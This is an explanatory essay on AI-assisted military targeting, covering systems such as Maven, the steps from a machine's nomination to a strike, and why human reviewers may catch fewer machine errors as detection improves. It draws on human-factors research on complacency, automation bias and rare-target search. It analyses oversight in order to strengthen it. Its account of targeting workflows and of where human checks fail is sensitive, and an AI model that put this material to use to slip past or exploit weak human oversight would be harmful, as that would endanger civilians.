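# Ironies of automation in AI-assisted targeting as machine perception improves

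## How does AI-assisted targeting work, and where does a person check it?

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to find, label and rank objects or people that an armed force might attack, while a person decides whether to attack them. The United States does this with the Maven Smart System, Israel with systems called Gospel and Lavender, and Ukraine with one called Delta. Much of this relies on machine perception, which is software that detects, labels and tracks objects or people in imagery and other sensor data. Better perception might reduce wrongful strikes, but an argument made in 1983 in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is that people get worse at catching a machine's remaining errors as it becomes more reliable. How much this matters for targeting depends on where in the process the person checks the software's output and what that person can find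 out.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have used such software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using fixed rules that always produce the same output from the same input. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and it is often hard to reconstruct how they produced a given output.

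Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a central difference between these weapons and decision-support systems is how a mistake leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack unless something intervenes, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts on it.

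People in the field often describe these arrangements as "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The same machine can work both ways. Blanchard and Bruun use the example of the US Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode in which the operator must order each engagement and an auto-fire mode in which the system engages the selected target by itself. An operator supervising a Patriot in auto-fire mode is on the loop. The terms therefore describe the system's settings and the operator's orders more than the hardware, and they don't indicate how carefully the person checks.

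### From an image to a target list

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to bring AI to the armed forces, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that programme. The system puts intelligence on a shared map and lets staff take a target from detection to strike without changing systems. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. US forces used it heavily in the 2026 war with Iran.

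Suppose that the target is a mobile missile launcher parked at the edge of a town. A satellite passes over, and computer-vision software searches the image for the types of object it has learned to recognise, such as launchers, towed guns, radars and ships. When such software finds one, a yellow box appears around the object on the user's screen, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, explains in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The box is a nomination: a possible target that the machine puts forward for human review. (In US doctrine the word also covers a staff's own formal proposal of a target.)

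As of 2023, the detections next appeared in real time on the screens of the whole headquarters staff, according to Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, an Army targeting officer, in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Analysts accepted or rejected them, and their verdicts also helped to improve the software. A reviewer (any person who checks a nomination before a strike) can probably check the label better here than at any later point, because the evidence for it is on the screen. The analyst can enlarge the image, compare it with last week's, or ask for a second look from a radar satellite. Any confidence score that comes with the label is a weaker guide, because image classifiers can attach high confidence to wrong labels, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn in *Beyond Targeting* (2026).

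The next step is fusion, which combines the image with other intelligence. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has risen significantly since. The system shows drone video, radar tracks, intercepted communications and documents on one map. Analysts used to collect these from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts, so it is now easier for a reviewer to see when an intercept contradicts the image. But to check the combined picture, the reviewer has to open the underlying reports, which takes time, clearance and sometimes knowledge of another language. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike that uses real types of technology. In it, an analyst receives a machine translation of an intercepted text message alongside the original. The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is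 unavailable, so the translation stands unchecked.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let users question this material in ordinary language, analyse documents they have uploaded, and look for patterns across thousands of separate detections. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), users can also generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the targets by strategic importance. Anthropic's Claude was the first model to do this work in Maven, but the Pentagon has since barred the company in a contract dispute and recruited others, including OpenAI. Summaries and rankings are harder to check than a yellow box drawn directly on the evidence, because the reader may never open the evidence behind them. Staff with limited time will also look hardest at the targets ranked near the top.

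The launcher is still only a candidate. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* lists the steps in order as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. Vetting checks that the intelligence is accurate, and validation checks that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. In the Army corps that Chabrier-Montijo describes, staff compare each detection with three documents that the commander has already approved: a list of the enemy equipment most worth hitting, a set of standards that a detection must meet, and a table of how and when to attack each type. They can also consult the no-strike list, which names places that forces may not attack, but this check depends on the list being up to date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air-campaign planners passing around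 spreadsheets and slides, so that someone with an old copy could strike a site that a colleague had already moved to the no-strike list. A shared database solves the problem of old copies, but it still lacks any information that nobody has entered.

### From the list to the strike

Before approval, the staff estimate collateral damage, which is the harm that a particular weapon, at a particular aim point, would probably do to nearby civilians and civilian buildings. The Pentagon's targeting manual calls for at least minimal collateral damage considerations in a target's electronic folder before vetting, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. Software can map the buildings near the launcher and calculate the reach of a blast. The reviewer sees an estimate and the assumptions behind it. Knowing who is inside the buildings would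 improve the estimate most, but overhead imagery seldom shows this. A reviewer who doubts the figure can ask for a drone to watch the street for some hours. A reviewer who accepts a mistaken report that the street is empty will carry the mistake into every later judgement.

A military lawyer then advises on whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military gain. Lawyers do not usually have sensors or informants of their own, so they work mostly from the folder and rely mainly on asking about gaps in it.

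*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how a strike request goes up the chain of command inside Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, as head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". By the time the request reaches the deciding officer, it carries an analyst's acceptance, a damage estimate and a legal opinion. The officer can refuse, delay or order more surveillance. But if the analyst accepted a wrong label and everyone afterwards relied on it, all three rest on one look at one image. The later reviews are independent checks only if someone brings in evidence from another source.

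The last step is choosing the weapon. Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or artillery units that could carry out the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Once a person approves, the system sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery's own computers. For aircraft, more people handle the plan. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (2026), targeting specialists at the flying unit check the match between weapon and target, and the officer with authority over the strike validates any change they make. How much the last person in the chain can see varies a good deal. A pilot or drone operator may have the launcher on camera and notice a family walking past it, while a gun crew fifty kilometres away has only coordinates.

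These steps don't always happen in a fixed order. The damage estimate depends on the weapon, for instance, so planners have to pick a provisional one before the commander decides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, sets out a cycle of six phases that may overlap, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of damage. It also separates deliberate targeting, for planned targets, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up too late for the plan. Deliberate planning of air strikes takes about three days. Under the manual, the same general standards of diligence apply to dynamic targeting, but staff may know less about the target before they attack it. A launcher that could drive away within the hour would normally fall under dynamic targeting, so the nominations with the least time for outside checking are often those that came most recently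 from a sensor.

### Three kinds of error

A nomination is wrong if the person or object nominated may not lawfully be attacked, or if the system has misidentified them. Wrong nominations can arise in two different ways, and a third kind of error produces no nomination.

The machine may mislabel an object, for example by marking a water tanker as a missile launcher. This is most likely when conditions differ from those in the training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe software trained to find tanks in European or winter scenes but then used in a desert. Soldiers who worked with Maven told Probasco that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed. An attentive analyst has a fair chance of catching the error, because the label doesn't match the picture.

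People can also misjudge whether something is a legitimate target when the system has labelled it correctly. In October 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The detection was correct, but people misjudged what the vehicle was doing there. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, identifies the three men inside as farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The strike killed two of them and blew off the right arm of the third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review.

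A building's status can also change while its records stay the same. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, that had once been part of a military base. US intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use, according to the preliminary military assessment that Klare reports. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused that error. Such a building can pass a check of the label because it matches the building and coordinates on the list. To catch the error, a reviewer needs recent observation, a newer record, or somebody who knows the town.

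Finally, the machine can miss a real target. The launcher sits under a net, no yellow box appears, and the launcher fires the next day. Reviewers cannot catch this by checking nominations, because the software never nominated the launcher. Somebody would have to search the imagery that the software passed over, and there is far too much of it. A Maxar executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day's pictures from that company's satellites.

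### Catch rate and approval rate

Two measures of the human check's performance are the catch rate, which is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, and the approval rate, which is the share of all nominations that they accept.

In a hypothetical case, the machine makes 100 nominations, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The reviewers reject 6 of the wrong ones and, out of excess caution, 4 of the right ones. They approve 90 of the 100 nominations, an approval rate of 90 per cent, and catch 6 of the 10 wrong ones, a catch rate of 60 per cent. The other 4 wrong nominations go forward to a strike. Someone who rejected every tenth nomination without looking would also have an approval rate of 90 per cent, but would catch, on average, only 1 of the 10 wrong ones.

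The approval rate alone does not show whether reviewers are checking carefully. If one nomination in 100 is wrong, flawless reviewers will approve 99 per cent. An armed force can read the approval rate from its logs, but to measure the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject, someone must establish afterwards which nominations were wrong, including those that ended in a strike nobody investigated. CSIS judges that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", which is partly a claim about the catch rate, but its article gives no figure for that rate.

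## Why would more reliable automation make its human checkers worse?

The catch rate is hard to measure in war, but *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives reasons to expect it to fall as the machine gets better. The short paper is mainly about industrial plants run from a control room, and it came out four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Investigators had found that operators' errors helped cause the accident, and managers, designers and regulators called for taking people out of such systems, as Strauch (2017) recounts in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. Bainbridge argued that automation would change the operator's problems without removing them, and could make some worse.

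### The operator in the control room

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, but the designer's own errors cause trouble later in the running plant. The operator still has to do whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" with little support. Usually the operator is left to check that the automatic system is working and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it isn't.

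Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator who wants to raise a temperature makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to the new temperature. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching the automatic system, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge adds that people learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. In 1983, some people already worried that automated plants relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

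Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. An operator whose system has run well for a long time won't be looking closely. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

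Bainbridge thought another problem more serious. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If designers can fully specify the rules for a decision, a computer will apply them faster than a person, to more variables and with more exact criteria. The operator cannot repeat the work in time to check it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for these decisions, it is also unclear whose answer should stand when the two disagree.

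### What carries over to target review

A target reviewer also monitors a machine, and the reviewer's attention is likely to fall as the machine's errors become rarer. Suppose an analyst reviews 200 of the machine's target nominations in a shift. If one in ten is wrong, the analyst sees about 20 wrong ones every shift and has good reason to keep looking for them. If one in a thousand is wrong, the analyst sees one every five shifts on average, and may come to expect the next nomination to be right because the last few hundred were.

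In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) describe the same change in hospitals and control rooms, where AI tools move people from active detection to passive oversight. They expect people to disengage further as the tools become more reliable. They cite a review of military, medical and other monitoring jobs in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes, but they accept that laboratory findings don't always transfer to real work, where experienced people can sometimes compensate. Target review is also less passive than watching a dial, because the reviewer has to respond to every nomination, so the half-hour limit doesn't apply directly. But a reviewer can still click "accept" without paying attention, just as an operator can fill in a log without paying attention.

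Having several reviewers may help less than it seems. Sharpe and colleagues warn that each member of a team may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch a failure, although very little research has tested this. In a targeting chain, the analyst knows that a lawyer will look at the folder later, and the lawyer knows that an analyst has already accepted the label.

Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge an image unaided. Analysts who searched raw imagery saw thousands of ordinary streets and lorries, and so learned to tell them from launchers. If software does the searching, new analysts will see mostly what it has marked. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Afterwards, doctors found a precancerous growth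 in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they did without the AI, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could account for some of the fall. The paper also cites research in which mental skills decayed faster than physical ones, which is a bad sign for target review because it relies almost entirely on mental skills.

Skill can decline without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The better the checker, the fewer additional errors the organisation finds by paying for more human skill, so it pays for less. In their worked example, staff and checker together find 86.8 per cent of errors with the weakest checker and 99.3 per cent with the best. When the checker first breaks down, the organisation that had the weakest one still finds 75.0 per cent, while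 the one that had the best finds 21.5 per cent. These figures are calculated from assumed values, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. They also apply to a breakdown that everyone knows about. When targeting software produces a wrong nomination, it still appears to be working normally, so reviewers get no signal that they need their unaided skill.

The share of errors that reviewers catch can fall even if they stay as attentive and skilled as before, because a better machine changes which errors remain. Bainbridge noted that automation takes away the easy parts of a job. Suppose a detector makes ten wrong nominations. Eight are easy to spot, such as a water tanker in clear daylight, and two are hard, such as a former barracks that now houses families. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the easy errors and 20 per cent of the hard ones, they catch 7.6 of the ten on average, or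 76 per cent. An improved detector makes only one easy error but still makes both hard ones. The same reviewers now catch 1.3 of the three on average, or 43 per cent.

This example assumes that people and machines find the same cases hard, which is often untrue. In unfamiliar terrain or weather, software may mislabel something that any analyst would recognise. If errors like these are the last to disappear as the software improves, the catch rate could stay level or even rise.

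Reviewers also depend on the machine for much of what they see. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. Targeting software can hide its own errors because it selects the part of the image reviewers see, the label on it and perhaps the reports beside it. According to Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, people tend to start from an AI's recommendation and then gather information to decide whether they agree, which can add human bias to the machine's error. Omissions are even harder to notice. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that leave out hazards they would otherwise report, because the hazards fall outside their assigned task. For example, a model told to look for launchers might not mark the playground next to one.

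Bainbridge's impossible task therefore exists in only some parts of target review. An analyst can check a yellow box by eye, but can't check a ranking of a thousand targets as fast as the software produces it. A reviewer can then judge only whether the top of the list looks plausible. But Bainbridge was writing about real-time checks, and planners of a deliberate strike have time to read the reports behind a nomination and work through the case from the beginning.

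### Where target review differs from a control room

Bainbridge wrote mostly about emergencies in a continuous process, where the operator has to stabilise a plant or an aircraft by hand. A target reviewer judges separate cases and can stop a wrong nomination just by saying no. Refusing can be dangerous if a real launcher is about to fire, but it takes no manual skill, so Bainbridge's points about clumsy takeovers matter little here. Her points about diagnosis matter more, because the reviewer still has to see a reason to refuse.

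Reviewers are also worse off than plant operators because they get less feedback. People running a plant by hand often see the effect of an action within seconds and can correct their own mistakes. A reviewer who approves a wrong nomination may never find out. Bainbridge's operators relaxed because their system had worked for a long time, whereas reviewers may relax because nobody has told them about the software's errors, which makes it seem more reliable than it is. If practical knowledge develops only through feedback, as Bainbridge argued, reviewers could handle thousands of nominations without learning which ones to distrust.

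### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers use "complacency" to mean monitoring a machine less closely than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and "automation bias" to mean following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies in settings such as aviation have found both forms of automation bias, and the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for their decisions.

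An analyst who has time to enlarge the image but accepts the software's box without doing so is complacent. If the analyst enlarges it, thinks the vehicle looks more like a tanker, and accepts the label anyway because the software is usually right, the error is automation bias, and looking harder would not have prevented it. Automation bias can also take another form, as when a lawyer assumes that a building cannot be a school because no warning from the no-strike list has appeared.

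### Endsley's automation conundrum

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, generalized the argument in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) and called it the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over when they must. Endsley uses "more automation" to mean automation used for more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels or across longer sequences of tasks.

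A more accurate launcher detector raises reliability, whereas letting the same system also merge reports, rank targets and propose weapons adds automation. The Maven Smart System now does all of these things, so if its reviewers became worse at catching errors, it would be hard to tell how much better perception contributed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which deals with automation bias in the military, offers some separate evidence on reliability. It cites a review in which people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

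The conundrum also doesn't specify how much worse people become at stepping in as automation grows more reliable. Some of the evidence for it comes from accidents, including 26 at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Accident records don't show how many other accidents the automation prevented. The conundrum concerns only how well the person can step in, so it doesn't imply that the person and machine together do worse overall.

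Endsley's later paper adds a reason why people may not correct the problem themselves. Someone who feels unsure usually slows down and looks for more information. But an analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were of a situation and how aware they actually were. So a reviewer who has lost track of what is happening in a town may feel no need to order another look.

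### When looking less often is rational

The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to the idea of complacency. A person with several things to watch cannot look at all of them at once, and it makes sense to look less often at the ones that seldom fail. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss a failure that happens between two looks. Proving complacency therefore requires showing that the person looked less often than they should have, not just that they missed a failure. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame the word implies. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they write that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

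In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson worked out the best way to monitor automation in a flight simulation where people did several tasks and a machine did one. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability did not justify checking it less often in that simulation. But when they applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently at first and became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit the idea that operators grow complacent.

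For target review, the objection comes down to comparing costs. A thorough check is worth making if

p × d × H > c

where p is the chance that the nomination is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal this, H is the harm of a wrongful strike and c is the cost of the check. If p falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the expected benefit of each check falls a hundredfold while its cost stays the same. At some point a sensible reviewer will stop checking everything thoroughly.

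With lives at stake, that point may be a long way off. Suppose one nomination in a thousand is wrong and a half-hour check exposes half of the wrong ones. Reviewers would then prevent one wrongful strike for every 2,000 checks, or 1,000 hours of work, about six months for one analyst. Most people would probably accept that much work to avoid killing a family, unless the delay put other lives at risk or the analyst could prevent more harm elsewhere.

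How much checking seems worthwhile also depends on who is deciding. The reviewer and the armed force bear the burden of checking, while most of the harm of a wrongful strike falls on strangers. Similarly, in Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that bears too little of the harm from errors invests nothing in human skill. In one comparison, the threshold was 6.1 per cent of the harm, or 3.4 per cent if the checker's breakdowns tended to last. Skimping on checks can therefore be rational for an armed force and still be complacent by the definition above, which counts all of the stakes.

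An individual reviewer may not have time to check every nomination thoroughly. An analyst who receives 200 nominations in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. If a thorough check takes half an hour, the analyst can complete at most 16, and only by ignoring the other 184. The best anyone could do may be to check the most doubtful cases thoroughly and glance at the rest. Whoever set the workload would then be mainly to blame for an error in the cases that got only a glance.

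## What do experiments show about people checking reliable machines?

If Bainbridge's argument is right, people who rely on a machine should miss more than people who do the same work without it, and they should miss a larger share of the machine's errors as those errors become rarer. Better machine perception makes errors rarer, so the evidence on rare errors matters most for target review. But some of the best-known experiments used machines that failed fairly often, and much of the evidence on the effect of rarity comes from people searching images for something unusual.

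### Watching a machine that seldom fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunction that the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one did.

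This result is about steadiness more than accuracy, because some of the people with an unchanging routine had one that was consistently poor. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that reports a higher error rate with constantly accurate automation. The steady machines in that comparison were also more accurate on average, so it doesn't show whether people relaxed because the machine was good or because it never changed. The difference matters for software that does well over desert and badly over snow. If people relax because of steadiness, reviewers might stay alert when using such software, provided they can see it failing.

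Parasuraman and colleagues also had people monitor the systems with no other task. These people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. This fits Moray and Inagaki's point about people with several things to watch. The result is fairly reassuring for an analyst who only checks nominations, but less so for an officer who checks them between radio calls.

*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) tested conditions closer to those that good targeting software would create. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring a display for failures, and in one they had to detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring. People trusted the automation more when it was more reliable, and their monitoring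 got worse as their trust rose. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) also describes two flight-simulation studies of reliability, trust and experience.

Bailey found that people monitoring highly reliable systems kept getting worse as they gained experience. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded from older data that people with constantly reliable automation learned to monitor it more efficiently. Both could be right, since a person can divide attention more sensibly among several tasks and still catch fewer failures. For target review, the number of failures caught matters more than how well people divide their attention. Experiments that show each participant only one failure need many people to estimate a catch rate precisely. People may also miss a failure because they have never seen one like it, even if they are paying attention.

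### Silent machines and wrong advice

Skitka, in *Automation*, describes an experiment better known from a 1999 article with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick and responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The other half had no aid, so the researchers could measure how much it changed what people noticed. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and other instruments never were. These students could therefore check the aid just by looking at another part of the same screen.

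The aid did not flag six of the events. Students who had it missed 41 per cent of these, while students without it missed 3 per cent. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students who had it followed the instruction 65 per cent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Blind faith doesn't explain why the students often followed the aid, because they underestimated its reliability. They guessed that it was about 81 or 82 per cent reliable, when it was 94 per cent reliable both in announcing events and in giving correct instructions.

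Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for students without it. They made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, but about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. An armed force that looked only at the total would conclude that the aid was a success, although its users caught barely a third of its wrong instructions. Because the aid failed on 12 events in 100, the experiment shows how people treat fairly common errors, but not how they would treat errors a hundred times rarer.

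People also make both kinds of error when using medical software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a test of software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Participants missed mistakes that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong, but when the alerts were correct, prescribing errors fell sharply. Neither interruptions nor harder tasks affected automation bias, whereas Bailey had found that the complexity of the monitoring task was one of the strongest influences on performance. The prescribing study concludes that the benefit of such software depends on whether clinicians can verify its advice, and that attempts to help them do so have had little success.

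*Black Box Warning* cites another study, in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary drugs. If they rejected the other three quarters, they caught 75 per cent of the errors, while the students in Skitka's experiment caught 35 per cent of wrong instructions. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but the gap is a reason not to treat the students' result as a fixed feature of human judgement. The clinicians had training in the subject and a heart trace to look at. A reviewer with a clear image of a vehicle is in a similar position, unlike one with only a machine's summary of intercepted calls.

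Alberdi et al. (2009) object to calling such errors "over-reliance" because the word suggests a single cause, which can lead to remedies, such as more training, that leave other causes untouched. They argue that people using alerting software can miss things through several mechanisms. For instance, a yellow box around one vehicle might draw an analyst's eye away from a bus beside it. The analyst could then miss the bus without having decided to trust the software about it.

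### Looking for something rare

Psychologists who study visual search have measured the effect of rarity more directly. In their experiments, the "target" is whatever people are looking for, and a miss is saying it is absent when it is there. A target reviewer is looking for wrong nominations, so the equivalent of a miss is approving one.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the displays did. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect.

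In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked whether people failed to see the rare targets or saw them and pressed the wrong key out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, birds, clothes and food, with no time limit. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the share of tools that people missed.

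| Displays with a tool | No chance to correct | Chance to correct: first answers | Chance to correct: final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People who could correct their answers made about as many mistakes at first as the others, but then fixed many of them. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had noticed many of the tools they "missed" and had answered too fast. That would be encouraging for target review, because an analyst can usually withdraw an approval before anyone fires. But misses after correction still rose from 4 to 10 per cent as tools became rarer. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but with only ten people, each of whom saw about 20 tools in the rarest condition, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, people still missed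 many rare targets even when they were penalised for answering too fast.

Most people in these experiments answered within three seconds, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray image and read fewer than 100 a day. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained the cancers radiologists miss. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a working hospital. They secretly added 100 mammograms to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of these showed cancer, but they were added slowly enough that the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where the share with cancer was 50 per cent.

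The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Detection software had marked the scans on both occasions, so the radiologists had some help.

Besides how common cancer was, the two settings differed in what was at stake. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reply that this difference should have made them more careful in the clinic, yet they missed more cancers there. They add that nobody can run a perfect version of the test, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with cancer as rare as it is in the clinic would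 require them to read thousands of healthy scans.

This is probably the most useful result for judging target review. The participants were experts with 5 to 30 years of experience, doing their own job with no second task, at a pace fairly close to an analyst's two minutes per nomination. But a wrong nomination may be easier or harder to recognise than a tumour, so the size of the drop may be different in target review.

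### Why people miss what is rare

Part of the explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting something unusual. Suppose that a faint shadow is ten times as common on scans with cancer as on scans without. If half of all scans show cancer, a scan with the shadow has a 91 per cent chance of showing cancer. If one scan in 100 shows cancer, the chance is 9 per cent. A radiologist who knows how rare cancer is therefore has good reason to be less alarmed by the same shadow. People who adjust in this way should also raise fewer false alarms. In the mammogram study, false alarms fell from 27 to 20 per cent, though the fall could have been due to chance.

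Earlier laboratory work by Gur and colleagues fits this explanation. They found that rarity did not change how well radiologists could tell diseased images from healthy ones, but a later reanalysis found a shift in how confident the radiologists were that disease was present. If target reviewers behave the same way, better software will not reduce their ability to tell right nominations from wrong ones, but it will make them slower to believe that a nomination is wrong. An odd shape on the roof of a supposed missile launcher might be enough for a rejection when one nomination in ten is wrong, but not when one in a thousand is. As with checking less often, some of this adjustment is sensible, but a 9 per cent chance of cancer still justifies a second look, and so does a 9 per cent chance that a supposed launcher is a school bus.

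Attention may account for much of the rest. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched online for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in either half or a tenth of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, a message asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task or something else. People did worse when their minds had wandered, and mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in most of the analyses. The researchers had expected it to explain only some of the effect, and they still think rarity has some influence of its own.

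The evidence that rarity causes minds to wander is less clear. When Ts were rare, people reported more mind wandering in searches that contained a T, but there was no clear difference in searches without one. The researchers also could not make anyone's mind wander, so tiredness might have caused both the mind wandering and the misses. Even when Ts were rare, they appeared in one display in ten, which is a high rate compared with the errors of a very good detector.

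If mind wandering is the main cause, the time someone spends on an image is a poor sign of how well they have looked at it. People in this experiment took slightly longer over displays without a target when their minds had wandered. By contrast, Fleck and Mitroff found that people had been speeding up before they missed a tool. A reviewer may therefore miss a wrong nomination by going too fast, or by looking at it for a minute while thinking about something else.

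*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in US airport screeners as in radiologists, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare. It also describes the effect as stubborn.

### Rare kinds of error

Wrong nominations might be fairly common overall while one particular kind is extremely rare. Data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, each appearing at its own rate, suggest that people may be more likely to miss the rare kind. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. For the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, they found 27 per cent.

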